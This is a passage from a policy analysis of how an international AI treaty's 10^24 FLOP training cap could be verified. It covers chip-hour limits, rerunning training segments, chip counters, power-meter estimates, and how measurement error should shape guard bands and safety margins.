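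The one-year figure cannot be achieved in practice. If the 74 per cent ceiling that Nvidia's engineers measured on an H100 also applies in FP8, the shortest possible time is about 16 months.

The 730-day figure requires each chip to deliver 989 trillion useful FLOP/s, but known runs were much slower. Llama's H100s averaged 400 trillion at full scale, and DeepSeek's H800s averaged 343 trillion. At those speeds, 16 chips would take five to six years. A small cluster may get more from each chip because it loses less time to communication. The *Deep Ignorance* runs averaged 558 trillion, which would give three and a half years. For H100s, 730 days is therefore a cautious estimate, near the fast end of what is plausible.

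The estimate is less cautious for newer chips. The draft measures a cluster by the same bit-weighted speed as US export controls, so one B200 counts as 2.3 H100s whatever number format it uses. Seven B200s would stay just under the limit if their combined memory is also below the draft's limit of 1,280 gigabytes. The FLOP cap counts every FP4 operation in full, but the cluster limit doesn't reflect the higher speed of FP4. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, seven B200s training mostly in FP4 would reach 10^24 FLOP almost three times as fast as 16 H100s in FP16, though measured utilisation is usually lower in shorter formats.

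MIRI's argument also applies only to the highest threshold. Scher and colleagues accept that an unmonitored cluster could reach 10^22 FLOP within weeks. It could also pass 10^23, the limit on further training of existing models, in 73 days under their assumptions, or in about six months at 40 per cent utilisation in FP16. A six-month run is long but not unprecedented, and it could substantially change a model already trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP.

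MIRI considered setting the 16-chip limit lower, at eight H100s. It expects intelligence services to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, is unsure about sites with 1,000, and thinks that finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. It admits that even the 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

### Checking a declared run

Inspectors of a declared run would have much better information than the outsiders who estimated the training compute of GPT-4 and Grok 4. They would have the training code and data before the run began, so they could work out the active parameters and the number of tokens themselves. With agreed conventions, their compute count could be accurate to about 10 per cent for a dense model. For a sparse model, the code would let them include the computation that the simple rule leaves out.

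A correct count of the declared run is useful only if the chips performed that run and no other. The draft lists several ways to check this, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, mechanisms built into the chips, and rerunning parts of a declared job. If the agency decides these methods are inadequate at a facility, the operator must switch the chips off.

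The broadest survey of such methods is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues. It proposes six layers of verification, so that if one fails, the others should still work. Some layers are on the chip, some are outside it, and some rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

Chip-hours are the easiest quantity for an inspector to establish, because the register lists every chip in a declared facility. They also set an upper limit on compute, since a chip can't run faster than its peak speed. An H100 job of 140,000 chip-hours or fewer cannot have passed 10^24 FLOP in any format. At Llama's speed, a 140,000 chip-hour job would perform only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so this test is strict by a factor of five. Inspectors can use it to clear small jobs without knowing utilisation or format, but a facility with 1,000 H100s reaches 140,000 chip-hours in six days.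 For B200s, which run faster in FP4, the limit falls to 31,000 chip-hours.

For larger jobs, inspectors need to know the utilisation. If they guess it, their compute estimate is uncertain by a factor of three, or six if they also don't know whether the run used FP16 or FP8. A declared facility would probably also run finished models for users, and inspectors would have to subtract those chip-hours from the total. The agency could make this easier by limiting the bandwidth between the chips that serve users. Training needs much more communication than running a finished model, so those chips could do little training.

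Inspectors can measure utilisation, rather than guess it, by repeating part of the run. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals. An inspector picks a segment between two consecutive copies, starts from the first with the declared code and data, and checks whether training produces the second. This confirms that the declared work took place and shows how long it takes on those chips. If a run has 1,000 segments, 5 per cent of which do not match the declaration, and inspectors repeat 60 chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.95^60, or about 1 in 20. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the test would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 42,000 H100-hours at Llama's speed.

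Calculations spread over many chips do not always give exactly the same result twice, because rounding depends on the order of the additions. Inspectors would need software that fixes the order, or a rule for how closely the results must match. Repeating segments also would not reveal work that the developer never declared, so inspectors would still have to account for the remaining chip-hours in the facility.

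### Counters built into chips

The counters in today's chips came within 2 to 12 per cent of the software counts in Nvidia's large jobs, but their readings pass through software that the chip's owner controls. That is acceptable when a company is checking its own work, but not when rivals are verifying a treaty.

*Part II* of a report on hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a system in which a small, separately auditable processor in a tamper-evident enclosure would monitor an AI chip's work and check it against agreed rules. The processor could confirm that a run had stayed under a FLOP limit without revealing the model's design to inspectors. The report also includes a worked example of verifiable FLOP counting for training on many chips.

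They consider four ways of adding such a system. Building it into new chips would be the most secure but the slowest. They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips no longer matter for leading models, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding a device to existing chips, for instance in place of the network card, would be quicker. New firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip, would be quicker still but would need the manufacturers' help. Ordinary software would be the easiest to install and the least secure.

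Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that ideal chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress towards them. They think one or two years might be enough to add devices to existing chips once inspectors are tracking them. Governments would have only 120 days to gather their chips, so a treaty would have to rely on inspectors at the sites in its first years.

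### Power meters and other outside signals

An inspector could also estimate compute from outside the chip, which would protect the developer's code and data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues devote a section to accounting for compute with analog sensors, and MIRI cites that section to support its claim that outsiders can verify a FLOP total.

One researcher has tested the idea on a small scale, using two of Nvidia's V100 chips, an older model that developers once used for leading AI systems. The estimator could read each chip's power draw and memory activity and the traffic between the two chips, but not the training code. The researcher ran 88 configurations of a language-model training script ten times each, varying model width, depth, passage length and batch size. The script processed random tokens in FP16. For each of 200 random splits, the researcher calibrated the estimator on two-thirds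 of the configurations and tested it on the rest. The true figures came from a program that counts operations from the matrix dimensions.

A linear formula using all three signals had a median error of 15.1 per cent. Power alone did better, at 12.9 per cent, so the other two signals added more noise than information. A small neural network using all three reduced the error to 10.4 per cent, or about 0.04 orders of magnitude, similar to the error of a careful count from the model's design. When the researcher tried to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25 per cent, and in the worst case the estimate was 41 per cent too low.

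These figures are encouraging but come from favourable conditions. The median error was 10.4 per cent, so half of the estimates were worse, and with the linear formula many were off by more than 20 per cent. Two chips lose little time to communication, whereas a cluster that reached 10^24 FLOP within a month would have about a thousand chips. All the runs used FP16, and a meter calibrated on them would probably undercount a run in FP8, because shorter numbers take less energy to process. The same person built the estimator and tried to mislead it, so a determined opponent might do better or worse.

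Inspectors could remove part of this error by calibrating the power meter on the segments of the declared job that they rerun. They could then use the power readings to check whether the chips did the same kind of work for the rest of the run. This is easier than estimating the compute of an unknown job from scratch.

### Objections to so low a limit

One reader of the proposal argued that the limit of 16 chips is far too strict. The reader calculated that 16 H100s running at half their FP16 speed would need 1,981 years to match the largest known training run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and noted that runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe. Even with a tenfold improvement in training methods, the reader estimated, 64 chips would need about 50 years to produce a leading model.

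The treaty's proposers replied that the disagreement comes mostly from the cap, because they want to prevent runs of 10^24 FLOP, not 5 × 10^26. With 64 H100s, a developer could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months at full FP16 speed, or in 15 months at 40 per cent utilisation. Another reader pointed out that training methods had improved by far more than tenfold over the past 50 years. At the threefold yearly rate the proposal cites, a tenfold improvement takes about two years. The objection therefore depends on whether the treaty's separate ban on research into better training methods would work. If the ban worked, 64 chips might be safe for decades, but even 16 might soon be too many if it failed.

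Another objection to a low cap is that it is harder to police. MIRI agrees that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000, but gives this little weight. It deserves more, because 1,000 H100s running at Llama's training speed per chip reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could find a site of that size. They propose tracing the chips through sales records, inspections, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers instead of looking only for large buildings. They expect this to work because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, but it would have to account for chips sold before the treaty.

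A low cap also gives up benefits, although the draft lets people keep using existing models and lets the agency permit runs above 10^24 for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues argue that waiting would do more harm, because once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains models. This argument supports a cap below the danger point but not 10^24 specifically, and they say they are not tied to that number. Either the United States or China could block a later increase, so a cap that proved too low could stay in place as long as either preferred it.

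## How much margin a factor of two or three adds

A threefold error in the count can use up almost none of a tenfold safety margin if the error is random, or nearly half of it if the error is biased. The table lists the main errors from the seven cases, each as a factor and, in brackets, in orders of magnitude.

| Source of error | Where it arose | Size | Direction of the count | Random or biased | What removes it |
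|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out attention | Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 | 1.06 to 1.14 (0.03 to 0.06), more with long passages | Too low | Biased | A formula that includes attention |
| Counting every parameter of a sparse model | DeepSeek-V3 | 18 (1.26) | Too high | Biased | The model's dimensions |
| Guessing utilisation | Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-120b | 1.7 either way (0.24) if the run is typical | Either | Random across developers, biased for each one | Timing a known job on the developer's cluster |
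| Not knowing the number format | Nvidia's four-bit runs | 2 on an H100 (0.30), 4 on a B200 (0.60) | Too low if the analyst assumes FP16, too high if FP4 | Biased | Training settings and logs |
| Wrong formula in the training software | A sparse job at Nvidia | 3 (0.48) | Too high | Biased | Counters on the chip |
| Including recomputed results | An image and video model at Nvidia | 1.3 (0.12) | Too high | Biased | A convention, plus the developer's settings |
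| Leaving out teachers, synthetic data and recomputation | EU AI Act (invented example) | 4.7 (0.67) | Too low | Biased | A definition in the treaty |
| Using the permitted tolerance | EU AI Act | 1.3 (0.11) low, 1.43 (0.15) high | Whichever suits the developer | Biased if the developer picks the method | A prescribed method |
| Working back from test scores | Closed models | 2.2 on average (0.34), 4 for GPT-4.5 (0.60) | Either | Partly both | Chip-hours or token counts |
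| Relying on leaks and remarks | GPT-4, Grok 4 | 10 to 31 (1.00 to 1.49), nominally | Either | Unknown | Disclosure |
| Using a formula from another site | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | About 3 (0.48) | Too high | Biased | Calibration on site |
| Reading compute from a power meter | 10^24 FLOP treaty | 1.1 (0.04), up to 1.7 (0.23) under deception | Either, low under deception | Random until someone deceives the meter | Calibration on repeated segments |

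Most of these errors are biases, so averaging over many runs would not remove them. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) is the standard guidance on judging a measured value against a limit. It comes from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), which drafts model rules for measuring instruments with legal uses. The guide applies to quantities with "an essentially unique true value" and assumes the measurer has already corrected every significant known bias. Training compute does not yet meet either condition. A treaty has to specify whether attention, recomputed results and synthetic data count, and inspectors have to correct the known biases, before anyone can calculate an allowance for the remaining error, which comes mainly from utilisation, number format and outsiders' guesses.

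### From an error to a guard band

Let L be the cap, R the compute that a developer reports for a run and T the true compute. The simplest model treats the ratio T/R as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. If the count has no bias, the distribution is centred on zero. Suppose that 90 per cent of true values lie within a factor k of the report. Then 5 per cent lie above k times the report, a point 1.645 standard deviations above the middle of a normal distribution. The standard deviation in orders of magnitude is therefore

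σ = log k / 1.645

For a factor of three, σ is 0.48 / 1.645, or 0.29. The chance that the run broke the cap is

P(T > L) = 1 − Φ(log(L/R) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its middle. A developer who reports half the cap is 0.30 orders of magnitude below it, or 1.04 standard deviations, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of a breach. The table gives the chance for other reports and errors. The last two columns match the intervals that Epoch AI attaches to its "Confident" and "Likely" estimates.

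| Reported compute | 90% within 1.3× | 90% within 2× | 90% within 3× | 90% within 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the cap | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half the cap | under 0.1% | 5% | 15% | 31% |
| A third of the cap | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| A tenth of the cap | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% |

A guard band is the gap between the legal limit and the highest measured value that inspectors will accept. Inspectors subtract it on a logarithmic scale, which means dividing the cap in FLOP by a factor. To keep the chance of a breach at 5 per cent or less, they divide by the error factor k, so with a factor-of-three error they accept reports up to a third of the cap. A stricter standard needs a wider band. OIML describes a common default of two standard deviations, which limits the chance of wrongly accepting a value to 2.3 per cent. With a factor-of-three error, that means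 dividing the cap by 3.8. The divisor rises to 4.7 for a 1 per cent chance and 7.9 for 0.1 per cent. If the error is only a factor of two, the last two divisors fall to 2.7 and 3.7.

These figures assume that inspectors knew very little about the run before they saw the report. If they know that most developers train far below the cap, a report at the cap is more likely to be an overcount. For example, if runs typically use a tenth of the cap, with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, Bayes' theorem lowers the chance that a run reported at the cap exceeded it from 50 per cent to 16 per cent, for a factor-of-three error. However, a cap would probably change how developers plan their runs. Those who want the strongest lawful model would aim just below the limit, where wrong decisions are most common, as OIML notes for factory inspections. The figures in the table are therefore the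 safer basis for a treaty.

A run can exceed the cap without causing a disaster. If danger were known to begin at ten times the cap, a run reported at the cap would have about a 1 in 3,500 chance of reaching that level with a factor-of-three error, and a 1 in 20 chance with a factor-of-ten error.

### Many runs under one cap

A 5 per cent chance of breaking the cap on each run matters if many developers train near the limit. If n runs have independent errors and each has a chance p of breaking the cap, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses a factor-of-three error.

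| Runs | All reported at half the cap | All reported at a third | All reported at 1/4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 56% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 96% | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | over 99% | 92% | 39% |

Fifty runs is a realistic number, since 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. To keep the chance of any breach among 50 runs at 5 per cent, inspectors would have to limit the compute reported for each run to about an eighth of the cap. If they reduced the measurement error to a factor of 1.3, they could accept reports of up to about 60 per cent of the cap at the same overall risk.

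The formula assumes that each run's error is independent of the others. If all 50 developers use a counting method that omits attention, all their counts will be too low. The chance that at least one run breaks the cap may then be lower than the formula gives, but if one does, many others probably do too.

### Adding the error to the safety margin

The safety margin already allows for uncertainty about how much training compute is dangerous. Suppose the drafters' best guess is that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, and they are 90 per cent sure that this is within a factor of ten of the true threshold. A cap of 10^25 then leaves a 5 per cent chance that danger begins below the cap. The drafters must decide how much to widen this tenfold margin to allow for error in counting compute.

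The cautious answer is to stack the two allowances, adding 0.48 orders for a factor of three to get 1.48. The cap would fall to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The alternative is to combine them as independent random errors. The distance between the true compute of a run and the danger point then has a variance equal to the sum of the two variances, so the allowances add as squares:

√(1² + 0.48²) ≈ 1.11

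That would put the cap at about 7.8 × 10^24. The combined figure is so much smaller because the count and the estimate of the danger point would both have to be far off in the wrong direction. The last column of the table gives the chance that a run reported at the cap passes the danger point if the drafters ignore the counting error and leave the margin at one order of magnitude.

| Error in the count (90% interval) | Stacked margin (orders) | Combined margin (orders) | Chance of passing the danger point with a one-order margin |
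|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 1.3× | 1.11 | 1.01 | 5.1% |
| 2× | 1.30 | 1.04 | 5.8% |
| 3× | 1.48 | 1.11 | 6.9% |
| 10× | 2.00 | 1.41 | 12% |

For a single run with an unbiased count, even a factor-of-three error hardly matters, because the uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous is much larger. *How to Catch a GPU* compares caps that differ by three orders of magnitude, which on a log scale is more than six times the size of a factor-of-three error.

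Consistent underreporting requires more margin than random error of the same size. If every report is too low by a factor of three, a cap of 10^25 allows runs of 3 × 10^25, and the chance that a run at the cap passes the danger point rises from 5 per cent to 19 per cent. Random error of a factor of three raises that chance only to 6.9 per cent. A bias shifts the effective cap by its full size, so drafters have to correct for it or, if they know only its upper limit, widen the margin by that factor.

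A bias cancels out if it affects both developers' compute counts and the estimate of the danger point. If drafters infer the danger point from existing models counted at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and developers use the same rule, leaving out attention lowers both figures by similar amounts, and correcting only one gains the drafters nothing. For the same reason, errors in the compute counts for the reference models matter as much as errors in developers' reports. Erben and colleagues discuss thresholds that move with technology, for example by staying one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. If that run is Grok 4, uncertainty about its total compute would put the threshold anywhere between 2.2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

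Random error also turns into bias when the party being measured can choose the method. Suppose a developer makes five defensible estimates of the same run, each with an independent factor-of-three error, and reports the lowest. On average, the reported figure will be 0.34 orders of magnitude (a factor of 2.2) below the truth, even though each estimate is unbiased. Existing law carries this risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to verify compute rules, finds that the jurisdictions it compares, including the EU and the United States, all rely on self-reported figures with no independent technical check. A treaty can reduce this problem by fixing the method before training starts. Where it leaves a choice, drafters should stack the whole range of results the choice allows.

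Repeated runs have a similar effect, because the most dangerous run is the largest one. If ten runs are all reported at the cap with independent factor-of-three errors, the largest will typically have used about 2.7 times the cap. The danger point is the same for all ten, so the chance that any of them passes it depends mostly on the largest. Keeping that chance at 5 per cent takes a margin of about 1.5 orders of magnitude, the same as stacking, or about 1.6 with twenty runs. Combining the errors as squares is therefore appropriate for one or two runs near the limit, but not for a worldwide cap that leads many developers to train close to it.

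These allowances can also be expressed as months of progress in training methods. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites, a twofold undercount gives a developer the equivalent of about 8 months of progress, and a threefold undercount gives 12. At a sixfold yearly improvement, the figures are about 5 and 7 months. The combined allowance for a factor of three, 0.11 orders of magnitude, equals less than three months of progress at either rate, and a whole tenfold margin would last 25 months at the slower rate and 15 at the faster one. Unless the treaty also stops progress in training methods, reviewing the cap a year late loses at least as much margin as a threefold undercount.

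### Charging every chip-hour at peak speed

A treaty could remove the need to estimate utilisation by counting every chip as if it ran at peak speed the whole time. The counted compute for a run would be the number of chip-hours multiplied by the peak speed, and the cap would apply to that figure. If inspectors know all the chips involved, the figure can never be lower than the true compute. A developer could still evade the cap by hiding chips or running separate jobs that nobody connects, but not by misstating utilisation.

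Counting chip-hours at peak performance overstates the compute that honest developers use. Llama 3.1 405B took about 29 million chip-hours, which at the H100's 16-bit peak comes to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, or 2.7 times the count from the model. DeepSeek-V3 would be counted at 2.9 times its simple count at the 16-bit peak and 5.8 times at the peak for FP8, the format it mostly used. The overcount would be larger for inefficient jobs. Pedersen and colleagues found that training utilisation on several large Nvidia clusters averaged about 20 per cent over two weeks, whereas they consider 35 to 50 per cent healthy. At 20 per cent, the count is five times the useful compute. If inspectors do not know the number format and use a B200's four-bit peak, a BF16 run at 40 per cent utilisation is counted at ten times the compute it used.

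Under a nominal cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer at 40 per cent utilisation could therefore perform only 4 × 10^23 useful operations, and one at 20 per cent only 2 × 10^23. The rule would favour companies with expert engineers and penalise sparse models, which tend to use chips less efficiently. It would also reward better utilisation, which may be good for energy use, but the amount of real training allowed under the cap would increase as software improved.

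Drafters could reduce the penalty for honest developers by raising the limit to match the highest credible utilisation. If no large run exceeds 60 per cent utilisation, a limit of 1.67 × 10^24 FLOP, counted at peak speed, keeps useful compute at or below 10^24 FLOP. For H100s training in FP16, that limit is about 468,000 chip-hours. A developer at 60 per cent utilisation could use the full 10^24, one at 40 per cent about 6.7 × 10^23 and one at 20 per cent about 3.3 × 10^23. Honest developers could therefore use at least a third of the cap, and inspectors would need to know only the chips, the hours and the number format.

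This approach caps available operations instead of useful ones, but drafters still face uncertainty about utilisation when they convert a danger point in useful FLOP into a limit on available FLOP. If they use the top of the utilisation range, the conversion cannot allow too much compute.

### Who should bear the error

OIML distinguishes the consumer's risk, that an inspector accepts something that breaks the limit, from the producer's risk, that the inspector rejects something that complies. A wider guard band reduces the consumer's risk and increases the producer's. How wide to make it is a policy decision, because it depends on how bad each mistake would be.

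The simplest rule compares the measured value with the limit, so both sides share the risk of error. Regulators often add a maximum permitted uncertainty so that nobody can rely on a very poor measurement. The EU's AI Act works roughly like this, which is reasonable when passing the threshold only brings extra duties. But under a cap, the developer benefits from a lucky undercount while everyone else is exposed to the danger.

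The acceptable chance of a breach depends on how much worse it is to wrongly permit a run than to wrongly refuse one. If it is 19 times as bad, an inspector who minimises expected harm should permit runs with less than a 5 per cent chance of breaking the cap. A 1 per cent standard implies a ratio of 99. Those who expect catastrophe from a dangerous model would choose a much higher ratio, but they should apply it to the chance of reaching the danger point instead of the chance of breaking the cap, because slightly breaching a cap with a tenfold margin does little harm. If drafters add the measurement error to the safety margin and inspectors also demand a full guard band, the same error reduces developers' permitted compute twice.

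The allowance can go into either the cap or the guard band. A lower cap treats all developers the same, including those who keep excellent records, whereas a guard band based on measurement quality lets developers with more accurate counts use more of the cap. A developer whose count is within 10 per cent of the truth could use 91 per cent of the cap, while one whose count could be wrong by a factor of three could use only a third. That gives developers a reason to keep logs, measure utilisation and let inspectors rerun parts of the job. It also gives them a reason to overstate their accuracy, so inspectors would have to test the claimed error against their own measurements. If a developer didn't cooperate, inspectors could assume its chips ran at peak speed until it produced better evidence.

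Sanctions call for the opposite rule, which gives the developer the benefit of the doubt, as police do when they ignore a reading just above the speed limit. With a factor-of-three error in a compute count, inspectors would need an estimate of three times the cap to be 95 per cent sure of a breach, and nearly eight times the cap to be 99.9 per cent sure. For an outside estimate with a factor-of-ten error, the figures are 10 and 76 times the cap. If danger begins at ten times the cap, a government relying on such an estimate could not be 95 per cent sure of a breach until the estimate reached the danger point.

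Inspectors should measure a run again if its measured compute falls between the level they permit and the level they may punish. This range widens with the measurement error. For a factor-of-three error it runs from a third of the cap to three times the cap, and for a count accurate to 10 per cent it is only about a fifth of the cap wide. The monitoring thresholds in several proposals would help. Scher and colleagues, and the two proposals with a cap of 10^27 in *How to Catch a GPU*, all start monitoring at a hundredth of the prohibited level. Even to an outsider with a factor-of-ten error, a run at the cap would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of looking too small to monitor. Outside estimates are therefore accurate enough to decide whom to inspect, provided that someone knows the run exists.

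Comparing the two counting methods is an easier check, but its usefulness depends on how large a gap prompts an inquiry. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than a factor of ten between a developer's two counts as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold may suit a reporting law, but under a cap with a tenfold margin, a developer could understate one count ninefold without raising an alarm. Since the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, a threefold gap would be a better reason to ask for the logs.

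Overcounting also causes problems. Honest developers may stop cooperating if they regularly fail inspections because inspectors assume the worst. Governments may suspect that rivals are using the counting rules to hold them back, as happened when uncorrected seismic formulas overstated the size of Soviet nuclear tests. A large guard band is easier to justify when the developer can shrink it by supplying evidence.

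### A run under a cap of 10^24 FLOP

Suppose that a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP and its drafters believe that danger begins at 10^25. A developer trains a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. It uses 1,000 H100s in BF16 for 17.5 days, or 420,000 chip-hours. The simple rule gives

6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP

The inspectors correct the known omissions before they consider any margin. The model's width is 4,096 and its training passages are 8,192 tokens long, so attention adds a sixth to the simple count, or 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP. The treaty also counts the compute the developer used to generate a trillion tokens of training data with a private 30-billion-parameter model, which was 2 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^12, or 0.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The corrected total is 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 27 per cent higher than the simple count and still below the cap.

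Whether the inspectors should accept it depends on how well they can check it. The table uses a 5 per cent limit on the chance of a breach.

| Evidence | Error (90% interval) | Highest count accepted | Chance that this run broke the cap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's estimate with no access | 10× | 1.0 × 10^23 | 42% | Inspect |
| The developer's chip-hours with a guessed utilisation | 3× | 3.3 × 10^23 | 34% | Ask for more |
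| A documented count within a 30% tolerance | 1.3× | 7.7 × 10^23 | 4% | Accept |
| Logs checked against chip counters and repeated segments | 1.1× | 9.1 × 10^23 | under 0.1% | Accept |

For simplicity, every row assumes that the central estimate is correct. A real outside estimate would probably differ from 7.6 × 10^23, and it might make the same run look lawful or far above the cap.

Counting the run's chip-hours at peak speed would give 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a strict version of that rule would prohibit the run. The version that allows for 60 per cent utilisation would permit it, because the run used 420,000 chip-hours and the limit would be 468,000. The run's actual utilisation was about 40 per cent by the simple count and 51 per cent with attention and the synthetic data included, and the higher figure is only a little below the 60 per cent allowance.

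If the inspectors accepted the corrected count with a factor-of-three error, they could be 95 per cent sure only that the run had used less than 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 0.64 orders of magnitude below the danger point. If the error were reduced to a factor of 1.3, that upper limit would fall to 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the whole tenfold margin would remain.

The developer also has a strong reason to help. Under the factor-of-three guard band, it would have to cut the run to 44 per cent of its planned compute. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs about a million dollars, so this one would cost roughly $760,000. Repeating 60 of 1,000 segments would add about 6 per cent, or $46,000, plus the inspectors' time. In return, the developer could use more than twice as much compute than the guard band would allow. The check also removes an uncertainty that would otherwise reduce either the developer's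 allowance or the public's safety margin.
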